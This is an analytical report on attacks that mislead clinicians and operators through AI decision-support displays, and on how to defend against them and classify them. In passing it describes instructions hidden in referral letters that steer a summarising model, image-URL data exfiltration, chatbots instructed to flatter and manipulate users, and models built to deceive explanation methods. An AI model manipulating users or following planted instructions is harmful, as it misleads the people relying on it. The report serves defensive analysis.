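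Asking a nurse to rate her trust after every alert would be impractical in a hospital. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from previous answers instead. None scored above 0.5 on a scale where 1 means finding every moment of low or high trust with no false alarms. Fan and colleagues propose a similar defence against adversarial explanations, in which the system communicates differently when it predicts that a user is vulnerable. This defence would need more accurate predictions than any of the five methods gave.

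None of these trials included an attacker, and the treatment for low trust could help an attacker. The researchers told GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each diagnosis, even if it didn't believe the diagnosis was correct. Fan and colleagues gave the model much the same instruction to produce their adversarial explanations. If an attacker had corrupted a sepsis tool and a nurse had rightly begun to doubt it, an adaptive system would respond by persuasively defending the false output.

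### Showing doubt, chart faults and sources

A display can also tell people how doubtful an output is. After finding that planted errors lowered physicians' scores, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to limit the harm in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families.

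Physicians with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a display can help professionals, although the true benefit could be small. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The overall score can't show whether the light also made physicians reject sound advice, or which of the additions helped.

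The traffic light gives users a second opinion. Stating a model's own confidence may help less, since Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between an explanation alone and an explanation shown with the AI's confidence. A second opinion also makes some attacks harder, because if an attacker altered ChatGPT's answer, three other models would still check it. But if all the models read the same patient record, an instruction hidden in a referral letter might mislead all of them, and an attacker who controlled the screen could turn the light green.

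*MisVisFix* (2025) presents a dashboard that uses language models to detect, explain and correct misleading charts. It cites a finding by Pandey and colleagues that shortened axes significantly change how people interpret data. A detector can find a shortened axis but can't determine whether the magnified difference matters for the patient. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) concerns a different remedy, adding context to the chart. On a chart of blood oxygen, that could be a band marking the patient's usual range.

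Citations help only if people check them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Consistent with this, people in an experiment by Irons and colleagues accepted far fewer wrong answers when they had three relevant paragraphs to check than when they had an AI explanation. A citation should therefore open at the sentence that supports the claim rather than at the cover of a long guideline.

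Those paragraphs came from genuine articles. Lee and colleagues' injected instructions included invented meta-analyses, and an attacker who could also plant a matching document would pass a citation check. The check helps catch claims that a model has made up, because it confirms that a source contains the claim, but it doesn't confirm that the source is trustworthy.

### Warnings against a manipulative system

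*AI Watchdog* reports a rare test of a defence against deliberate manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 US adults use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate people at ten points, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. A separate language model monitored each conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the person to reconsider.

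The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30.

| Group | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No defence | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no defence. The researchers had expected the forced reply, another cognitive forcing function, to work best. Its result limits what one can conclude from the carbohydrate trial but doesn't show that forcing is harmful, because the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly from each other. The briefings may also have helped, since their results fell just short of significance.

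Many of the steered choices had no clearly wrong answer, so someone who accepted a reasonable suggestion after a compliment counted as having complied. The hotel choice is better evidence because the chatbot promoted the hotel with the lower rating and the higher price. Fifteen of the 30 people without a defence chose that hotel, compared with 4 of the 30 who saw dismissable warnings.

People rarely reported the manipulation even when they resisted it. They could flag any suspicious message, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the dismissable warning did not significantly increase flagging. A hospital that tested a warning by asking staff whether they had noticed an attack might therefore reject a warning that worked.

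Other warnings have failed. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased text. Their opinions moved towards the views in the suggestions, and warning them about the bias before or after the task made no difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the influence of promoted products.

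Timing may explain the difference. The dog named a particular tactic just before a choice, while the writing assistant's warnings were general and came before or after the task. But the studies also measured different outcomes, and an opinion about society can change without any single moment of decision.

Even the successful warning was tested against an easy opponent, a chatbot that followed a fixed schedule and did not try to avoid detection. A real attacker could test messages against the monitor until one got through, or trigger false alarms about honest advice.

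### Authentication, second readings and records of origin

Technical controls are meant to keep false content off the screen, so they don't depend on anyone noticing it. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), a catalogue entry on false reports from industrial equipment, recommends several such controls but gives no success rates. Readers therefore have to infer from the attacks what each control would stop.

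Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. In one common method, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation:

code = F(key, message)

If an intruder changes a current reading from 400 to 0, the message's authentication code no longer matches and the screen can reject the message. These codes would have stopped the attack tool that Kleinmann and colleagues placed between the controllers and the operators' screen, if both requests and replies had carried them. For old controllers that can't calculate codes, MITRE recommends adding a separate device to the line or using an encrypted connection.

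A recorded message still has a valid code the next day, so each message also needs a time or serial number to prevent replays. Authentication still can't protect against a compromised sender. If an attacker has changed the prompt template behind a hospital's explanations, the hospital's server will attach a valid code to each persuasive but false explanation. Practice Fusion's opioid alert would also have passed authentication, because it came from the company that was supposed to send it.

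A second measurement can catch some false messages from a genuine sender. A power company could compare the voltage a controller reports with the reading from a separate meter, whose data reach the operator by another route. An attacker would have to falsify both readings to fool the operator, which is harder when the two devices don't share a network.

Instruments never agree perfectly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. If the alarm sounds only when readings differ by more than 5%, an attacker can falsify a value by 4% indefinitely. MITRE's version of the check also requires a mismatch in the device's hardware address. This reduces false alarms, but the check would miss a genuine controller that an attacker had taken over, because its address would be correct. MITRE's *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020), an older version of the entry, adds that defenders should watch for alarms that the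 attacker can't suppress, such as those for lost communication.

A sepsis score is harder to check because no instrument measures risk directly. A second program could recalculate the score, but it would repeat the error if it read the same falsified lactate result. A nurse can take the patient's blood pressure by hand or repeat the blood test. These checks don't rely on the record, but they take time and test only the model's inputs.

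Provenance records show where each item on the screen came from. For an AI summary, they might give the source document for each sentence, the time, the model version and the prompt template. They could help an investigator trace a strange recommendation to a line in a referral letter. They might also have shown doctors that a drug company had helped to design the opioid alert, but only if Practice Fusion had recorded this honestly. The failure of the "Sponsored" labels suggests that telling people accurately where content came from will not always protect them.

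### When a defence causes more mistakes

Every warning takes some attention. By simple arithmetic, the *AI Watchdog* group with dismissable warnings saw about 13 warnings in 28 chatbot messages, and about 4 of these came when the script called for no manipulation. That may be tolerable for half an hour, but over months on a ward it would add to sepsis alerts that are already mostly false. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to repeated warnings and that varying a warning's appearance slows this only somewhat.

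Pauses take time. If a nurse handled 60 alerts in a shift, a 10-second pause on each would take 10 minutes and a 30-second pause would take half an hour. The Patriot crew had about a minute in all. The title of *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on measures against bias in AI-supported decisions, refers to this shortage of time.

A defence can also make people reject the truth. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. Warning participants that its training data favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive, so those who were warned were more likely to keep their misconceptions.

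The earlier formula shows when this matters. Suppose a defence halves the share of wrong outputs that people accept, from 0.40 to 0.20, but raises the share of right outputs that they reject from 0.05 to 0.08. If 5% of outputs are wrong:

before: 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 6.75%

after: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 8.60%

The defence causes more mistakes than it prevents, even though it looks impressive in a test that uses only wrong outputs. It reduces mistakes only if:

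e × (fall in *a*) > (1 − e) × (rise in *r*)

Here that means more than about 13% of outputs must be wrong. The same calculation gives rough thresholds for two of the experiments.

| Change in the display | Mistakes when the AI is wrong | Mistakes when the AI is right | Reduces mistakes if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented defence | 40% → 20% | 5% → 8% | 13% of the time |
| Forcing designs in place of ordinary ones (Buçinca and colleagues) | 92% → 73% | 28% → 33% | 21% of the time |
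| Matching paragraphs in place of an AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | 60% → 19% | 2% → 16% | 25% of the time |

Both experiments used an AI that was wrong at least a quarter of the time. With a more accurate AI, the same changes could have made decisions worse.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In the invented case, the defence prevents 1 acceptance of a wrong output per 100 decisions and adds 2.85 rejections of right ones. It would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output did at least three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might if the wrong output recommended a dangerous drug.

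The result also depends on the situation in which staff use the defence. For a nurse who sees only sepsis alerts, 80% of which are false, the hypothetical defence would cut wrong decisions from 33% to about 18%. If an attacker has already falsified one patient's output, it would cut the attacker's chance of success from 40% to 20%.

A hospital could reserve pauses and warnings for alerts, for treatments that are hard to reverse, or for cases where two independent readings disagree. An attacker who learned the rule would try to avoid triggering it. If the rule depended on a second reading, the attacker would have to falsify that reading too.

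## Where interface threats belong in a threat model

To choose among defences, a hospital needs a list of what an attacker could do and where. Security engineers produce that list by threat modelling, which *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes in four steps. The engineers first diagram how data move through the system and mark its trust boundaries. They then list the threats, choose countermeasures, and check whether they have missed anything.

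To list the threats, many engineers use STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- *Spoofing* means pretending to be another person or program.
- *Tampering* means changing data or software without permission.
- *Repudiation* means doing something forbidden in a way that leaves no proof of who did it.
- *Information disclosure* means reading data without permission.
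- *Denial of service* means making a system unavailable to the people entitled to use it.
- *Elevation of privilege* means gaining rights that one isn't supposed to have.

### Drawing the sepsis tool

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram, with shapes for people and programs and arrows for the data that pass between them. For a sepsis tool like COMPOSER, the flow in brief is this:

1. Laboratory machines, bedside monitors and staff write measurements into the patient's record. Letters from other hospitals arrive there too.
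2. A cloud platform copies the measurements, calculates the score and writes it back into the record.
3. A high score triggers an alert in the chart.
4. The nurse clicks a reply, which silences the alert and may open a chat with the physician.
5. The physician decides what to order.

Data cross a trust boundary when an outside letter enters the record, when measurements go to the cloud, and when the score comes back. Most engineers would mark all three crossings, but they might well leave out the boundary between the screen and the nurse, or the one between the nurse's message and the physician, who may never see the score. They might also forget that some data flow from the nurse back to the tool, since the nurse's reply affects what the tool shows next.

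Threat model diagrams usually show users as external entities, outside the system under analysis. An analyst who draws the nurse that way has little reason to ask what she will conclude from the screen. Ditz and colleagues instead draw the human overseer as a process inside the system. One of the assets they aim to protect is the overseer's "epistemic access", meaning a sufficient understanding of how the AI works.

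For the sepsis tool, the asset can be narrower: the nurse's correct understanding of what the display tells her about a patient. A hospital needs a version of this that it can test. One option is to compare what nurses believe with what is true:

misunderstanding = chance of sepsis that nurses infer from the display − share of patients with that display who have sepsis

About 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct at its planned setting. If nurses who saw only the alert put the chance of sepsis at 60%, the misunderstanding would be 40 points, even though every alert was exactly what the model produced. An attacker who spent a week discrediting the tool might lower their estimate to 2%, which is 18 points too low. The measure is an average, so it would not reveal an attack on a single patient. It also leaves out what the nurse learns by examining the patient, which may correct a misleading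 display.

### The six letters on the ward

With the diagram and the asset in place, the analyst can go through the STRIDE letters at the last few steps.

| Threat | Example at the interface of the sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A chat message that seems to come from the nurse tells the physician that the patient has no infection |
| Tampering | An intruder replaces the factors listed beside an alert with ones that suggest dehydration |
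| Repudiation | Someone rewords the alert for one night and then restores it, and the hospital has no copy of what nurses saw |
| Information disclosure | None that causes a wrong decision by itself |
| Denial of service | A flood of false alerts leaves the nurse no time for the real one |
| Elevation of privilege | An intruder with a clerk's account falsifies a confirmation screen, so that a physician approves an order the clerk could not place |

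The repudiation threat could have serious consequences for the nurse. Suppose the hospital stores each score and each reply but not the wording or layout on the screen. After a patient dies, the record shows a score well above the threshold and a click on "No infection suspected". The nurse looks careless, and she can't prove that the screen showed her something else.

An attacker can also alter the record of a conversation with a chat assistant. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, describes attackers who delete or edit messages in a user's chat history to hide what they did. It notes that many chat programs load the history only once, when the user opens the conversation, so the user may not notice the change.

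Information disclosure is different because data can leak through an interface without misleading anyone. In one technique in MITRE's catalogue, an attacker gets a language model to include an image in its answer, with private data written into the image's web address. The user's program fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server. The leak is serious, but it doesn't change the user's decision, so it isn't an interface threat as defined here. A leak can still help someone prepare an attack that does, for example by revealing how nurses replied to past alerts.

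Denial of service is easy to recognise when the screen goes blank. MITRE's *Denial of View* covers temporary interruptions that end when the interference stops, and a separate entry, *Loss of View*, covers lasting ones that MITRE says require hands-on work at the equipment, such as a restart. An analyst who checks only whether the service is available will miss the denial of service in the flooding example, where the server is running and the screen is full but the nurse doesn't have time to assess every alert. If she can assess 15 alerts an hour and 60 arrive, a real alert has a one-in-four chance of getting her attention within the hour, assuming she takes them in no particular order.

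Elevation of privilege is the category an analyst could most easily apply too broadly. In a sense, every successful interface attack elevates privilege, as when someone who can't prescribe drugs gets a physician to prescribe them for him. But a category that covers every case of persuasion doesn't help to sort threats. The table therefore uses it only for attacks in which the attacker gets a specific order placed through an account with rights that his own account lacks.

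### What STRIDE misses

Suppose a patient's heart rate has been 80 beats a minute for 22 hours and 125 for the last two. A dashboard plots one point per day, the daily average:

(22 × 80 + 2 × 125) / 24 = 83.75

The chart shows 84, close to yesterday's 80. The number is correct, and the axis is labeled "daily average". A nurse who glances at the chart will probably conclude that nothing has changed, although the last two hours should worry her.

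If a manager authorized to set up the dashboard chose the daily average, his choice fits none of STRIDE's threat categories. Nobody pretended to be anyone else or changed any data. His change is recorded in the settings log, no information leaked, the chart loads promptly, and he acted within his permissions. This is true whether he was careless or wanted the ward's patients to look stable before an inspection.

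STRIDE does catch an intruder who makes the same change to a chart setting, because an unauthorised change is tampering with the configuration. But the analyst would know only that someone could change the setting. To see why that matters, she would also have to know that sepsis can develop within hours and that a daily average hides it, and nothing on the checklist prompts her to find out.

STRIDE can also miss users' distrust of the system when an attacker has caused it, because the distrust outlasts the attack. STRIDE would help while the attacker was causing false alerts, perhaps by tampering with the measurements, but none of its threat categories would apply once the attacker had stopped.

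One repair is to ask about each part of the display: could someone read everything here correctly and still make the wrong decision? The analyst should also ask who chose this way of showing it and what that person gains. Almost any chart favours some reading, so a hospital can keep these questions manageable by asking only about display choices that would change a patient's treatment. The heart rate chart is one of these, but an ugly colour scheme probably isn't.

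### Choosing countermeasures and checking the result

The earlier product *s* · *a* gives a rough way to compare countermeasures. Here *s* is the chance that a false output appears, and *a* is the chance that someone accepts it.

Take a hospital that expects six attacks a year, with all numbers invented. One attack targets the score on its way back from the cloud and produces a false output 90% of the time. Five use instructions hidden in referral letters, which a language model reads when it summarises the patient's record, and succeed 50% of the time. Staff accept 40% of the false outputs. The expected number of wrong decisions is:

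1 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.36 a year

If authentication codes cut the 90% to 5%, the total falls only to 1.02, because the codes don't affect the letters. The hospital could instead tell staff to compare every output with the patient's own measurements before acting. If this halved acceptance to 20%, it would reduce the threat from both routes and lower the total to 0.68.

The rule's advantage can disappear once correct outputs are counted. If the tools also give 1,000 correct outputs a year, and the rule makes staff reject one more in every 500, it adds two wrong decisions and prevents 0.68. Authentication codes rarely make anyone reject a correct output. But the rule would also catch some of the tools' ordinary mistakes, which may well be far more common than attacks. The hospital has to do the whole calculation with its own figures, and it will have to guess several of them.

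The hospital can check the result by following one real alert from the blood sample to the order and comparing each stage with the diagram. This will probably reveal things missing from the diagram, such as who can edit the alert's wording, how the supplier's updates arrive, or what the screen shows when the server is down. The hospital should also test the nurses' understanding. If half of them say that a blank cell means "low risk", the threat model has missed a threat, even if every listed threat has a countermeasure.

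### How existing catalogues file the problem

An analyst can start from a public catalogue of threats. The main catalogues all list interface attacks, but in different places.

MITRE's catalogue for industrial control systems lists *manipulation of view* (T0832) under the tactic Impact. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve. Impact is the harm itself, whereas earlier tactics include getting in and staying hidden. MITRE defines manipulation of view as an attempt to manipulate the information that operators or controllers receive, and warns that misled operators may issue commands that cause serious failures. The entry also applies outside the control room, adding that false data in business analysis systems can lead to bad management decisions. It seems to be about false values, though, because it describes a process whose real state differs from the reported one, whereas the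 heart rate chart reports no false value.

ATLAS has an entry closer to AI decision support, *LLM trusted output components manipulation* (AML.T0067). The attacker uses prompts to make a language model's answer look trustworthy, for example by changing its tone, links, suggested next steps or citations. Citations have their own entry, with three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation to material that the attacker supplied. Only the last would pass the citation check described earlier.

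The July 2026 release of ATLAS lists this technique under Defense Evasion, which is an odd place for it. MITRE describes that tactic as trying to avoid detection by "AI-enabled security software", such as a malware detector, but describes the technique as evading detection by users and manipulating them into certain actions. Defense Evasion is also the eighth of 16 tactics in the catalogue's usual order, so an analyst who follows this classification would treat a persuasive false answer as cover for a later step in the attack. But when the attacker wants a physician to prescribe the wrong drug, the false answer can be the final step.

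MITRE could fix this without moving the entry, because ATLAS allows a technique to have several tactics. Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, already appear under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Adding Impact to the entry on trusted output would cover both uses. The Defense Evasion heading may also change. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the organisation split that tactic in April into Stealth and Defense Impairment in its catalogue for business networks, but ATLAS still used the old name in July.

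ATLAS defines Impact, its category for harm, to include eroding confidence in an AI system. One Impact technique is corrupting a dataset so that users trust it less and waste effort correcting errors. ATLAS therefore classifies some attacks that cause underreliance as harm in themselves, but it classifies the main technique for causing overreliance as a way of hiding.

OWASP gives the problem its own category, *human-agent trust exploitation* (ASI09), in its December 2025 list of ten risks for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as give answers. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe it as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. They present all ten risks as drawn from experience, but they name an example for only six, which don't include ASI09.

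Two security companies' summaries suggest how broad the category is. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists "fake explainability" as an attack method. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* says that unsafe designs, and not only attackers, can exploit trust, which would bring design faults into the category. The category still assumes an agent that asks for approval, so it would fit a sepsis tool that only shows a score less well than one that drafts the antibiotic order and asks the physician to confirm it.

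| Entry | Catalogue | Where it sits | Likely effect on the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of view | MITRE, industrial control | Impact | Believes a false picture |
| Denial of view and loss of view | MITRE, industrial control | Impact | Has no picture |
| LLM trusted output components manipulation | MITRE ATLAS | Defense Evasion | Trusts a false answer |
| Erode dataset integrity | MITRE ATLAS | Impact | Stops trusting the data |
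| Human-agent trust exploitation | OWASP, AI agents | Its own category | Approves a harmful action |

### A separate layer, a last stage or a usability problem

These choices reflect a disagreement over whether to treat the interface as the last stage of attacks that begin elsewhere, as a usability matter outside security, or as a separate layer with its own threats. Two earlier cases are useful tests of these views. An opioid maker paid for Practice Fusion's alert, which offered extended-release opioids alongside much safer treatments. In Li and Yin's manipulated explanation, the attacker leaves the recommendation unchanged but falsifies the reasons for it.

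MITRE's industrial catalogue fits the view that the interface is a last stage of an attack, and there is a good argument for that view. The attackers in the earlier technical demonstrations all got in before the output reached the screen, and a defender who closes those routes doesn't have to interrupt nurses with warnings about correct outputs. A manipulated explanation fits this view if an outsider produced it by changing the hospital's prompt template, because that change is the earlier stage. Limiting who can edit the template might prevent it.

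The Practice Fusion case doesn't fit this pattern. No one broke in, and the company itself put the menu on the screen, so the chance *s* that the misleading display would appear was 1. Protection therefore depended entirely on *a*, the chance that a doctor would go along with it. A hospital's security team can't detect a sponsorship contract between two other companies, even if signing it counts as the earlier stage.

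One argument for leaving interface threats to usability specialists is that ordinary faults are common. A misleading chart can affect patients every day without an attacker, and designers and clinicians are the ones who know how to test it, since they can watch nurses use it. Most security engineers can't judge whether a daily average hides sepsis. Even the Practice Fusion case supports this view, because an independent clinician could have found the fault by comparing the menu with the federal guideline of March 2016, without suspecting anyone of taking money.

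However, the review would have had to be independent, because Practice Fusion's own staff had disregarded the guideline. The menu would have passed a narrower usability test that checked whether doctors could find the options quickly. The manipulated explanation is even harder to catch. Li and Yin's participants rated false reasons about as highly as honest ones, so false reasons would pass a test based on users' opinions.

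The best argument for a separate layer is that the decision-maker's understanding can fail even when everything beneath it is sound. Listing that understanding as an asset gives the analyst a reason to ask who chose the options on a menu and who paid for them, which is the right question about Practice Fusion. For the manipulated explanation, she can ask whether the reasons on the screen match the model, which the hospital could check by recalculating them separately. That would catch an intruder who rewrote the weights, but not a model built to deceive the explanation method itself, like the one by Slack and colleagues.

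A separate layer has drawbacks too. A falsified score would appear under both tampering and the interface, and two teams might each assume the other was dealing with it. The layer could also become a catch-all for every possible misunderstanding. OWASP's category has some of this problem if it includes both deliberate deception and unsafe design, which need different countermeasures.

Treating the interface as a separate layer works best for these two cases, but they favour that approach because in both the attacker can succeed without corrupting the recommendation or the patient's data. For the attack on the electricity control room, where false readings entered through the network, treating the interface as a last stage would work about as well. A practical arrangement is to list each attack once, by its point of entry, and add a column for what the decision-maker would wrongly believe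 as a result. Attacks with no point of entry, such as a sponsored menu, get their own rows. Usability tests then become a countermeasure, and someone has to be responsible for running them.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act separates the two subjects in much the same way. Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret their output correctly and override it. It names automation bias and expects overseers to be able to remain aware of it. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

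Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing who is entitled to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A sepsis tool that counts as a medical device would normally have the later date.

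A system already on the market on the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps decide what counts as high-risk. The term now excludes systems that suppliers intend solely for purposes such as user assistance. An advisory screen for plant operators could therefore fall outside both articles because of how its supplier describes it.

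Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers design faults fairly well. If nurses read a blank cell as "low risk", for example, the system has failed to help them interpret its output. But the article does not mention deliberate attempts to mislead the overseer, and awareness of automation bias offers little protection even against accidental errors. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all taken a course on evaluating AI output, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

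Article 15 covers attacks by outsiders, and an explanation or a score is plausibly an "output". It would probably apply to an outsider who rewrote the prompt template behind a hospital's explanations. Its examples of attacks involve training data, model components, deceptive inputs, confidentiality and flaws in the model. None involves the display, although the list is not exhaustive. It is less clear whether Article 15 applies when the attacker changes the alert inside the hospital's record software. That software is often another company's product, so the AI supplier could argue that its own system ends at the point where it sends out the score.

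Practice Fusion's alert followed fixed rules, so it probably wouldn't count as an AI system under the Act. If a model had chosen the menu's options, Article 15 would still not fit, because neither the company nor its sponsor was an unauthorised outsider. Article 14 might fit if the menu kept doctors from interpreting the model's output correctly. The closest match is in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Regulators would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm.

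One article makes the overseer's understanding a design requirement and the other protects outputs from outsiders, but neither explicitly requires a supplier to protect that understanding from attack. The Act provides for the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could settle whether a supplier's duty covers only the score or also the screen where a nurse reads it.
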